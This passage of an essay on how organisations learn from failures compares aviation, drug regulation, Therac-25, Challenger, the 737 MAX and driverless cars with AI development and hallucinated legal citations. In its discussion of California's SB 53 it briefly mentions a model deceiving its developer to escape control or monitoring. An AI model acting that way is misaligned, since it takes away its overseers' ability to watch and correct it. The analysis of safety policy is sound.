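Madsen and Desai also estimated how quickly organisations forget. According to strategy+business, they found that after one year organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failure, but only 34% of what they had learned from success. If forgetting continued at a constant rate, half the knowledge from a failure would be gone in about six years, and half the knowledge from a success in less than eight months. Madsen and Desai inferred these percentages from how well past launches predicted later ones, rather than measuring knowledge directly, so any fault in their equation would affect the results.

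Airline data provide a rough check on the rocket figures. Haunschild and Sullivan's equation fitted better when they used only the previous three years of failures than when they used every failure since 1983. It fitted better still when they gave a failure from three years ago a third of the weight of one from last year. This suggests that organisations forget faster than the rocket figures indicate. But several generations of AI models appear within three years, so even a lesson that lasted only that long could help with later models, if it still applied to them.

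A company can also stop acting on a lesson it still remembers. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler found that drug companies focused on safety after a serious error, then gradually drifted back towards innovation until another serious error made them focus on safety again. On this account, caution helps to prevent serious failures, but a long period without one weakens that caution. Drug companies may be a better comparison for AI developers than rocket makers are, because their profits depend on bringing out new products.

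### Why near misses teach less than accidents

A near miss should be the best lesson, because it reveals a danger without harming anyone. Airlines have many near misses. The nine largest American carriers averaged about three accidents and 18 serious incidents a year between 1986 and 1996.

In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (2016), Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley asked whether American airlines could keep getting safer now that accidents are so rare. They found that airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents. Near misses led to improvement only when there were obvious signs of a major risk, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016). Madsen told the newspaper that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry, but that those considered "benign" might be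 "slipping through the cracks".

This agrees with Dillon and Tinsley's laboratory work on near misses. Airlines learned from some near misses, so specialists in a real organisation seem to do somewhat better than the volunteers in those experiments. But airlines paid most attention to risks that had caused accidents before, and a new kind of danger is likely to seem harmless until it causes an accident.

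Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines with more varied accidents later had fewer accidents, and those with more varied incidents later had fewer incidents. In their separate analyses of accidents and incidents, they did not test whether experience with minor incidents led to fewer accidents, which is the kind of transfer people hope for from minor AI failures.

### Other people's accidents

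Companies can learn from other companies' failures. *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (Baum and Dahlin, 2007) examined the accident costs of large American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. A railroad learned mainly from its own experience when its accident rate was close to the level it regarded as acceptable, apparently because it saw little reason to look beyond its own operations. When the rate was further from that level, it learned less from its own experience and more from other railroads'.

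Dahlin and Baum returned to the same industry and period in *My Accident or Yours?* (2025), which found that railroads learned more from other railroads' accidents than from their own. The lessons reached managers through outside investigators' recommendations and new regulations, not simply through reading about a rival's crash and drawing their own conclusions. They conclude that "failures are too important to leave for organizations to learn from on their own."

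This result weakens the claim that an AI developer has to release its own products early to learn. A developer could learn from a rival's failure if someone independent investigated it and told the rest of the industry what went wrong. The result also weakens the sceptics' claim that people don't learn from failures, because these railroads did learn, though with a lot of help and some compulsion.

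Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet reviewed this field in *Opportunity, Motivation, and Ability to Learn from Failures and Errors* (2018) and grouped the conditions for learning under the three terms in its title. An organisation needs the opportunity to learn, meaning failures it can observe. It also needs people with the motivation to examine those failures and the ability to work out their causes and change how things are done.

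*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes Amy Edmondson, a Harvard professor who asked executives how many failures in their organisations really deserved blame. They usually said perhaps 2% to 5%, but said that 70% to 90% were treated as if they did. People who expect blame lose motivation and keep quiet about failures, so their colleagues can't learn from them either.

These studies measure what organisations learn from failures that somebody has already noticed, because an exploded rocket or a derailed train is hard to overlook. They don't estimate what organisations learn from hidden failures, which is the main limit on applying the statistics to AI.

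### How aviation learns from events without victims

Aviation has tried to create all three conditions. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes and dangerous situations to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it, because pilots might not confess to the agency that can suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

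Airlines run similar programmes of their own. Risk and Regulation's *The invisible work of risk management* describes flight safety investigators who work inside airlines. They review short staff reports of minor incidents and near misses and decide which to investigate. They can recognise patterns across events that each seemed harmless to the person who reported it.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. It is independent of both the airline and the FAA, which may have approved a faulty part or procedure. The NTSB publishes the probable cause and makes recommendations, which can reach every airline, including those that have never had that kind of accident. It can't write regulations or punish anyone, and American law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.

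Confidential reporting still misses anything that nobody notices. Airlines have fewer failures to study as they become safer, so Flight Safety Foundation (2022) wants them to learn from ordinary flights as well. It argues that a good outcome can hide a bad process, and that looking only at hazards gives a distorted picture of how people work.

The same approach would help with AI. If hospitals had regularly checked a random sample of patients for whom Epic's tool gave no alert, they would have found missed sepsis cases without waiting for anyone to report one. Checking samples would take more work than reading complaints, but it is one of the few methods discussed here that could reveal a hidden failure.

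### What the new AI laws require

Governments have begun to require reports of AI failures. The table compares the main duties in the European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models. The two state laws identify them mainly by how much computing was used to train them.

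| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and of high-risk systems once the postponed rules for those apply | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
| In force | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" for general-purpose models; for high-risk systems usually 15 days, ten for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |

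All three laws focus on serious events. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. In each case the harm must already have happened, so if a pharmacist catches a dangerous dose suggested by a chatbot before the patient takes it, nobody has to report it under this definition.

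California goes slightly further. Its list includes theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, but only if either results in injury or death. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This last category does not require anyone to be hurt, so it covers one narrow kind of near miss, though the developer has to detect the deception before it can report it.

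Reporting deadlines don't help with hidden failures either. The EU's 15-day reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of a serious incident, and a company that never compares its system's output with what happened to patients may never become aware of one. A law could require such comparisons, and the EU does require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. But the reporting duty by itself gives a company no reason to look harder for failures, and may even discourage it from looking.

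The laws also do little to spread lessons between companies. Under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, the provider investigates its own incident, although the authorities can step in. California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential reports and, from 2027, publishes an anonymised annual summary. Neither arrangement provides an equivalent of the NTSB, whose investigators routinely establish the causes of accidents and publish them for the whole industry. If AI developers resemble the railroads, this is a serious gap, because the railroads learned most from outside recommendations and rules.

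Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed public report on how a model escaped its controls could help someone repeat the attack. Aviation handles a similar conflict by hiding who made a mistake while publishing what went wrong. AI regulators could often do the same, but it will be harder to conceal which company a report is about because there are only a few frontier developers.

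## Accident histories: drugs, aircraft, reactors, medical machines and cars

Unlike statistics, the history of a single accident can show who saw the early signs, what they took them to mean and whether they acted. But historians mostly write about accidents that became famous, often because they killed many people or led to a new law. They rarely write about faults that an engineer fixed in time or harms that nobody traced to a cause. Famous cases can therefore show how reform happens and what delays it, but not how often failures lead to reform.

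Each history can show what signs came before the failure, whether anyone noticed it, how soon anything changed, and whether the lesson carried over to a different kind of failure.

### Two drug disasters and two laws

In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug that was very effective against streptococcal infections. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its safety, and began shipping it as "Elixir Sulfanilamide" in early September. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats.

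The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines, could seize the product only because it was sold as an "elixir", which implies alcohol, and contained none. Massengill would have broken no law if it had called the product a "solution". The FDA put almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. If people had drunk the rest, roughly 4,000 more would have died at the same rate.

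There had been many earlier signs. The head of the FDA pointed out that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had killed and blinded people and was still doing so. The agency had assembled an exhibit of harmful or worthless products that were legal to sell. According to FDA's *Part II*, a history of the law, the exhibit included a tonic containing radium and an eyelash dye that had blinded at least one woman.

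A bill to replace the old law had been before Congress since June 1933. Cavers, who helped draft it, describes its slow progress in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Two government agencies fought over which of them would police advertising, and apple growers wanted judges to be able to overrule the limits on pesticide residues. Newspapers, which earned money from drug advertisements, said little. The New York Times put the bill on its front page once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

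President Roosevelt signed the bill in June 1938, about eight months after doctors reported the first deaths. The FDA credits a public outcry over the deaths with pushing it through. Cavers thought that some new law was always likely and that the public barely noticed this one. Five months after it passed, consumer organisations were still writing to ask what had happened to the bill. He thought the deaths mattered most for what the law contained. After them, lawmakers added a section that required a manufacturer to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Cavers thought the disaster could well have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier versions.

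Congress wrote a rule for all new drugs instead of only banning diethylene glycol, so the rule also applied to a drug that did harm in a completely different way.

That drug was thalidomide, a sedative that a German company introduced in 1956 and that was sold in more than 40 countries. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States, and the FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, who had joined about a month earlier. In FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, the agency's historian John Swann says she thought the evidence was closer to testimonials than to clinical research. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) notes that she did not necessarily believe the drug was unsafe. Merrell had not proved that it was safe, and under the 1938 law that was enough reason to refuse.

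In early 1961 Kelsey learned from a British medical journal that people taking thalidomide had developed painful nerve damage. She then asked Merrell for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, partly because she had studied how drugs cross the placenta. Late that year doctors in Germany and Australia independently linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or stunted limbs. The drug caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide, including about 17 in the United States.

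This is one of the best historical examples of transfer, but it was also a near miss. The FDA had only seven full-time and four part-time staff to review all applications for new drugs, and a drug could go on sale automatically if the agency did not respond within 60 days. Merrell complained to Kelsey's superior, who supported her. The law also let companies distribute unapproved drugs for experimental use. More than 1,000 doctors received thalidomide this way, and their patients included over 600 pregnant women. About ten of the 17 American cases came from this supposedly experimental use.

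The law that followed was only partly a response to thalidomide. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug prices since 1959, and a former company executive had told him that some products didn't work. Kefauver was struggling to pass his bill, and American newspapers paid little attention to the birth defects until July 1962, when his staff leaked Kelsey's story to the Washington Post. President Kennedy signed the bill that October.

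The most important rule in the 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments required companies to prove that a drug works. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, so that rule would not have stopped it. Other parts of the law addressed the disaster more directly, such as tighter control of experimental drugs and a requirement for patients' informed consent. *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* records that Congress dropped the price controls that had been Kefauver's original aim. The disaster prompted Congress to pass a bill that was already pending.

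### Sudden harm and slow harm

Political scientists call an event like this a *focusing event*, a sudden, harmful and widely known event that pushes a problem onto the political agenda. Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea in the 1990s, noted that the public and officials learn of it at almost the same time, so officials can't quietly decide how to present it. He also found that such events lead to new policy mainly where organised groups are ready to use them. Kefauver's staff were one such group, and so were the officials who had spent four years pressing for a new drug law when the elixir deaths began.

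Suddenness helps explain why the elixir changed the law and dinitrophenol did not. The elixir killed its victims within a few weeks, and a laboratory could find the poison in the bottle. Dinitrophenol harmed people over several years, in separate places. Still, this explanation is easy to overuse. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) observes that scholars now routinely say new regulation follows crises, tragedies or scandals. Anyone who looks back from a law will usually find a tragedy before it, and will miss the tragedies that no law followed.

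Leaded petrol did both kinds of harm. In October 1924 five workers died after making the lead additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, some of them after hallucinations and convulsions. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol, and its makers suspended sales. Sales resumed after a committee appointed by the Surgeon General found in 1926 that there was no good reason for a ban, provided that the industry followed safety rules. The committee also asked for more research.

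The rules dealt with large doses that poisoned workers within days. They did nothing about the small doses that everyone else breathed in for years, which damaged children's brains without symptoms a doctor would have noticed. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters in new cars, and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. The public alarm of 1924 came early enough to prevent nearly all of this harm, but it probably made the harm more likely, because once the deaths at the plants stopped, people could believe that the industry had solved the problem. The case matches the selection argument almost exactly, with half a century between fixing the visible failure and fixing the hidden one.

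### Three Mile Island

The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 began when a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Confusing instruments led the operators to misjudge the state of the reactor, and part of its core melted. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, blame a long-standing habit of improvising to deal with minor faults and not systematically reporting them, because nobody could treat every oddity as a crisis. People in the industry had knowledge that would have helped, but it never reached anyone who could act on it.

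The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators made a similar mistake. That reactor was running at low power, so it was not damaged. Engineers who studied the event wrote warnings that did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

A presidential commission reported within seven months of the accident and criticised both the regulator and the companies. Before the end of the year the companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, compares their performance and circulates lessons among them. A system of this kind would have passed on the Davis-Besse warning. Company executives supported INPO, as they now knew that an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

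American reactors ran more reliably in the following decades, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. It is hard to say how much of that was due to INPO. The regulator introduced new rules at the same time, and operators gained experience. Companies also had a financial reason to improve, because they lose money whenever a reactor shuts down.

The accident at most ended a boom in reactor building that was already fading, though some people think stopping construction was its main effect. Companies had been cancelling orders since the mid-1970s, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. After the accident, regulators approved no new reactors for construction for more than 30 years.

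The dispute matters for AI because an industry can reduce accidents by learning to run its machines better or simply by building fewer of them, which requires no learning. If it builds fewer, people may turn to an alternative that does more harm. In this case the alternative was often coal, whose smoke kills people gradually, without any event that would make the news. Wildavsky made much the same complaint about the unseen victims of caution.

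### The Therac-25 and its harmless messages

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and government records. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had fitted its earlier machines with hardware that stopped the beam if something was wrong, but it relied largely on software for the Therac-25. AECL left programming errors out of its safety analysis because it assumed that testing had dealt with them.

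The machine stopped so often that its operators took little notice. *The Operator Interface* quotes one operator who said this was "not out of the ordinary". The screen showed the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual did not explain. Most of these messages had nothing to do with patients' safety. A therapist at one clinic said that a single type of fault occurred about 40 times on some days. After a minor fault, the operator only had to press the P key to carry on.

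On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, quickly corrected it and started the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. She pressed P to restart the machine, as she usually did. The patient, who died five months later, had already received about a hundred times the intended dose and was getting up to find help. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

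This case is a problem for the hopeful view of early failures. The operator had seen the machine fail many times, always with minor consequences, and had concluded that its failures were harmless. That conclusion fitted nearly all of her experience. Someone who sees a chatbot make a hundred trivial mistakes may likewise conclude that its mistakes are trivial.

AECL had better reasons to be suspicious. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it blamed a switch, modified the machine and told customers that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. In February 1986 it told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that the Therac-25 could not have caused a patient's burns and that apparently nobody else had suffered similar damage. Leveson and Turner show that the company gave the same assurances in Tyler a month later, although it certainly knew about Hamilton. The clinic put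 the machine back into use on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator got the same message, and another patient received an overdose and died within three weeks.

The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, found the cause by repeatedly working through the operator's actions with her. The fault appeared only if someone edited the prescription very quickly, as an experienced operator would. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster. Without Hager's persistence, the cause might have stayed hidden much longer.

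An older machine, the Therac-20, had the same programming error. At the University of Chicago, its fuses blew as often as three times a week when new students used it, then not at all for months. The students' unusual typing mistakes triggered the error, and the machine's hardware cut off the beam before anyone was harmed. The staff saw these near misses as a nuisance, and a physicist there worked out the cause only after he heard about the Tyler accidents.

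In February 1987, after a second overdose in Yakima, AECL announced a hardware circuit that would stop the beam after a single dangerous pulse. Leveson and Turner point out that such a circuit protects against a wide range of faults, including ones nobody has found. It was a much better response than the new switch, but AECL announced it only after six overdoses and 20 months.

Other manufacturers do not seem to have learned from the Therac-25 overdoses, the best-known software accident in medicine. *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017), a review of the field 30 years later, reports that similar radiation overdoses still happen, engineers still replace hardware safeguards with software, and investigators still blame operators for design faults. The review gives no overdose rate per treatment, so patients may be much safer than they were in 1985, even though the practices that caused the accident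 continue.

She contrasts this with SUBSAFE, a safety programme that the US Navy created after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963. Before then, the Navy had lost a submarine every three years on average. In the next 54 years, it lost no submarine in the programme. SUBSAFE allows safety decisions to rest only on verifiable evidence, not on estimates of how unlikely an accident is. Submarines improved for other reasons too, but the Navy would have lost about 18 at the old rate, so this is one of the clearest cases of an organisation learning a lasting lesson from an accident.

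### Challenger, Columbia and the normalisation of deviance

Operators of the Therac-25 ignored messages they did not understand. NASA engineers examined and documented a danger at every step and still got used to it, a process for which the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance".

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to damage them under the original design, but on some early flights it did. Vaughan found that each time a sign of danger appeared, NASA and its contractor formally acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk, and launched again. At each review they compared the damage with what they had accepted the time before, not with the original standard. Every step looked small, so they did not notice how far the standard had moved. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger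 Tragedy*, Vaughan says that they "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk."

On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters for the shuttle Challenger, argued against launching because the boosters' seals might fail in freezing weather. According to Barkett and colleagues, years of pressure to keep to the schedule had reversed the burden of proof, so NASA required the engineers to show that the launch was unsafe. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

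In Vaughan's account, the Challenger disaster did not require anyone to break a rule or knowingly gamble with lives. The managers sincerely thought the launch was safe, and the 24 successful shuttle flights before it seemed to confirm this. Those flights were weaker evidence than they looked, because a shuttle with a 5% chance of disaster on every flight would still complete 24 flights safely about 29% of the time.

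NASA redesigned the joint, and no later shuttle was lost because of it. But another familiar problem destroyed Columbia in 2003, when foam came off the fuel tank during launch and struck the shuttle's wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) found that foam might have come off on every mission, and that it had come off one particular part of the tank on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. NASA had come to accept losing foam as it had once accepted damaged O-rings.

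NASA therefore kept only the narrowest lesson of Challenger, about the O-rings, and did not learn how it had talked itself into accepting them. Vaughan describes both accidents as a "gradual slide into disaster" and adds that a long run-up should have given NASA more chances to stop. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that she largely wrote the official report's chapter on the parallel between the accidents, so the report's agreement with her is weaker support than it seems. The facts about the foam, however, don't depend on her theory.

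The Columbia Accident Investigation Board said it had no confidence that other fixes would make the shuttle safer unless NASA also changed its management. It predicted that people inside the agency would resist those changes.

### Two crashes in five months

Civil aviation has some of the best systems for learning from accidents, but they did not prevent a second Boeing 737 MAX crash. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, faulty sensor data caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

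Boeing had fitted larger engines to an old design, which changed how the aircraft handled, and added MCAS to compensate. According to Barkett and colleagues, MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing then gave it more power over the aircraft and let it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable at the time. Boeing employees did much of the FAA's certification work, and FAA managers overruled agency engineers who raised concerns about the process.

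After the first 737 MAX crash, investigators soon suspected the right system. Boeing and the FAA told pilots how to counteract it while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA estimated at the time that without a repair the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its working life, but it let airlines keep flying the plane. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX only after the second crash, in Ethiopia.

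People had noticed this failure and largely understood it, but they took the risk that another accident would happen before the repair was ready, and one did. So neither selection nor misreading explains what went wrong. AI developers take a similar risk when they leave a model in use while they work on a known fault.

### Three ways to build a driverless car

Driverless cars are a closer comparison for other AI systems, because they also learn from data and several companies developed them at different speeds. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB investigators found that the car had detected her more than five seconds before impact. But the software kept changing its classification of her, and Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians away from a crossing. The safety driver was looking at a phone, as the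 experiments on complacency would predict for someone monitoring a machine that nearly always works.

Uber suspended its road tests for nine months, resumed them with two people in each car, and sold the business in 2020. Its safety changes dealt with inattentive drivers and late braking. They would have done little to prevent the next well-known failure, which happened at a company that had removed the driver.

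In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a collision is normally sensible, but Cruise had apparently not planned for a person under the car.

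The company did more damage to itself by concealing what had happened. It told regulators about the collision but did not make clear that the car had dragged the woman. Three weeks later California suspended its permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024. Regulators acted quickly, which could count as a success for learning from failure, but the easiest lesson for other companies to draw was about honesty with regulators, not engineering.

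Waymo expanded more slowly. It started as a Google project in 2009, opened a driverless service to the public in one part of Phoenix in 2020, and then added other cities one at a time. Its researchers compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians.

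The figures come from Waymo, though others can check them against public crash reports. The distance is also too short to show much about deaths. American drivers kill about 1.3 people per 100 million miles, so human drivers would probably have killed fewer than one person over that distance. A good average also doesn't mean that Waymo has found every fault. In December 2025 it recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, and the school district reported that they had continued to do so after an earlier update.

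Waymo's record is good evidence that a company can release a dangerous technology in stages and keep serious harm rare. It is weaker evidence that the slow pace kept harm rare, because Waymo also started earlier than its rivals, had a very rich parent company and may have had better engineers. Waymo learned from millions of miles in traffic on public roads, so its success supports careful deployment rather than waiting until the technology is perfect.

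### Are AI companies drifting in the same way?

Barkett and colleagues argue that the companies building the most advanced AI are now in a position like NASA's in the years before Challenger. They use Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX to illustrate four mechanisms. *Production pressure* makes safety work look like an obstacle. *False assurance from prior success* leads people to treat the absence of disaster as proof of safety. *Structural secrecy* arises when the ordinary division of labour keeps warnings from people who could act on them. *Erosion of independent oversight* happens as regulators come to trust and depend on the companies they regulate.

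They find all four at AI companies, and they cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as a sign that the danger is no longer hypothetical. The companies compete with each other, and so do their governments. The companies treat good test results and an uneventful release as evidence that the next, more capable model will also be safe. Safety researchers have resigned and complained that their employers put products first. The companies also write, apply and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing employees certified their own aircraft.

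Each of these observations is plausible, but they all come from cases that ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases show how drift works but not how often it leads to failure. Suppose that ten out of 1,000 organisations have a disaster, and that all ten had shown signs of drift, but so had 500 of the others. Someone who studied only the disasters would find drift every time. Yet only about 2% of the 510 organisations that drifted had a disaster, compared with 1% of all organisations, so drift would be a real but weak warning sign.

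They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, so drift is common. If it is common in organisations that haven't had a disaster, finding it at an AI company is weaker evidence of what will happen there.

Cases they did not choose give mixed results. AECL fits well, since it kept citing the machine's good record while patients were being burned. The elixir doesn't fit, because Massengill had no record with its new product to drift from. Kelsey faced strong commercial pressure at the FDA in 1960 and a deadline that favored Merrell, yet the FDA did not approve the drug. The law put the burden of proof on the company, and her superiors backed her.

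That last case supports one of their recommendations. They want developers who release a model in stages to stop after each stage unless there is positive evidence that the next is safe, and they want the people who can stop a release to be independent of those who want to ship it. The 1938 drug law and SUBSAFE worked in roughly this way and prevented failures that nobody had specifically foreseen. AECL's new switch and the instructions to 737 MAX pilots did not shift the burden of proof onto those who wanted to keep the machine or aircraft in use, and the next failure came within months.

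They describe both production pressure and false assurance at NASA, and both competitive pressure and weak oversight at Boeing. These histories don't fit their claim that AI is worse than the earlier cases because it combines mechanisms that previously appeared one at a time. Their point about opacity is stronger. An engineer can measure the erosion of an O-ring, but often nobody can say whether a strange answer from an AI model is an anomaly or normal behaviour, so it's hard to tell when a standard has slipped.

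Barkett and colleagues concede that AI companies also differ from NASA in a hopeful way, because the companies employ large safety teams and talk about these risks constantly. But NASA had the official Challenger report for 17 years before it lost Columbia, so knowing about the problem isn't enough to prevent another accident.

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to test whether companies are learning or their standards are drifting, without waiting for a disaster. The test uses companies' published safety policies, which they revise often. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information and tend to clarify or strengthen the rules, whereas drifting standards should produce revisions that follow competitors' moves and tend to loosen the rules. Barkett and colleagues leave this test to future work and concede that the evidence so far fits either explanation.

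The table compares the cases, with the most recent last.

| Case | Visible at the time? | Earlier signs | What changed, and how soon | Did it prevent a different failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, from the 1920s | Workers' deaths were, wider harm was not | Workers' deaths in 1924 | Rules for the industry in two years, phase-out after about 50 | No |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Yes, within weeks | Deaths and blindness from other drugs | Proof of safety before sale, in eight months | Yes, it helped keep thalidomide off the American market |
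| Thalidomide, 1956–61 | Not for several years | Nerve damage in users | Proof that drugs work and control of experiments, within a year of the discovery | Probably, since the rules cover all new drugs |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Same fault at another plant in 1977 | Industry inspections, within a year | Probably, but the cause of the improvement is disputed |
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | Patients' burns were, the cause was not | Blown fuses and constant error messages | Hardware safeguard, after 20 months | Not on other companies' machines |
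| Challenger, 1986 | Yes | Damaged seals on earlier flights | New joint, before flights resumed in 1988 | No, foam destroyed Columbia in 2003 |
| First 737 MAX crash, 2018 | Yes | Engineers' concerns about certification | Instructions to pilots within weeks, grounding only after the second crash | No, the same failure happened again |
| Uber, 2018 | Yes | Minor crashes during tests | Second person in each car, after nine months | No sign that it helped Cruise |
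| Cruise, 2023 | The collision was, the dragging was not at first | Complaints about its cars blocking traffic | Permits suspended, in three weeks | Too early to tell |

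## Everyday AI failures since 2022 and whether they recur

If people learn from an AI failure that makes the news, the same failure should become rarer afterwards. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought chatbots into everyday use, so there are now several years of records. Invented court citations are the best test case, because anyone can check whether a court decision exists, and judges write about the fakes they find.

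Such records show whether a failure recurs and how quickly a company fixes it, but not whether a slower release would have done less harm. The same systems reached most of the world at about the same time, so there is no comparison group.

### Mata v. Avianca

In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief opposing the airline Avianca's request to dismiss their client's injury claim. Their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT instead. The brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations. When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

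According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, the legal scholar Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about such material, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Castel punished them for bad faith as well as for the original error, because they had "doubled down" when they could have corrected it. As with Cruise, part of the lesson was about honesty with the authorities.

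The story became famous at once. The programmer Simon Willison guessed at the time that it would "inoculate" many lawyers against the same mistake, but two years later he called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025).

Within days of the first news reports, a federal judge in Texas ordered lawyers to certify that a person had checked any text written by AI. Other judges issued similar orders, and bar associations published guidance and ran courses. Stanford CIS analysed 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that the problem persisted despite these measures. Courts were still adding rules three years after Mata. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state rule requiring filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Most of these rules repeat lawyers' existing duty to check what they sign.

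### Why the count rose

Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, gives Charlotin's figures for the United States.

| Year | Cases | Fines and other monetary sanctions | Referrals for discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | Not given | Not given |
| 2024 | 37 | Not given | Not given |
| 2025 | 524 | 97 | 59 |
| 2026, to late July | 668 | 58 | 21 |

By 23 November 2026 the worldwide total was 2,334, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

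It is tempting to conclude that lawyers learned nothing, but the count depends on several things besides their care:

recorded cases = documents written with AI × share containing a fake citation × share filed without correction × share in which a court notices the fake and writes about it

Developers can reduce how often AI tools invent citations, and lawyers can reduce how often they file them unchecked. But use of the tools and the share of fakes that courts report can rise whatever anyone learns. American cases rose 14-fold between 2024 and 2025. If use tripled and courts became five times as likely to report a fake, the count would rise 15-fold even if everyone were as careless as before.

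Use of AI certainly grew. The American Bar Association's technology survey found that 30% of lawyers used it in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work in 2026, up from 80% in 2025. But even if every American lawyer had taken up AI in 2025, the number of users would only have tripled, so each would have needed to use it about four times as often to account for the whole rise. Some may have. People without lawyers also started using chatbots to write their court papers, and surveys of the profession don't count them.

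Detection is harder to measure. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) argues that better detection probably doesn't explain much of the increase, because it should also have turned up many cases from 2023 and 2024. This argument is only partly convincing, because the database depends on what judges wrote at the time, and people have little reason to recheck the footnotes of a lawsuit that ended two years ago.

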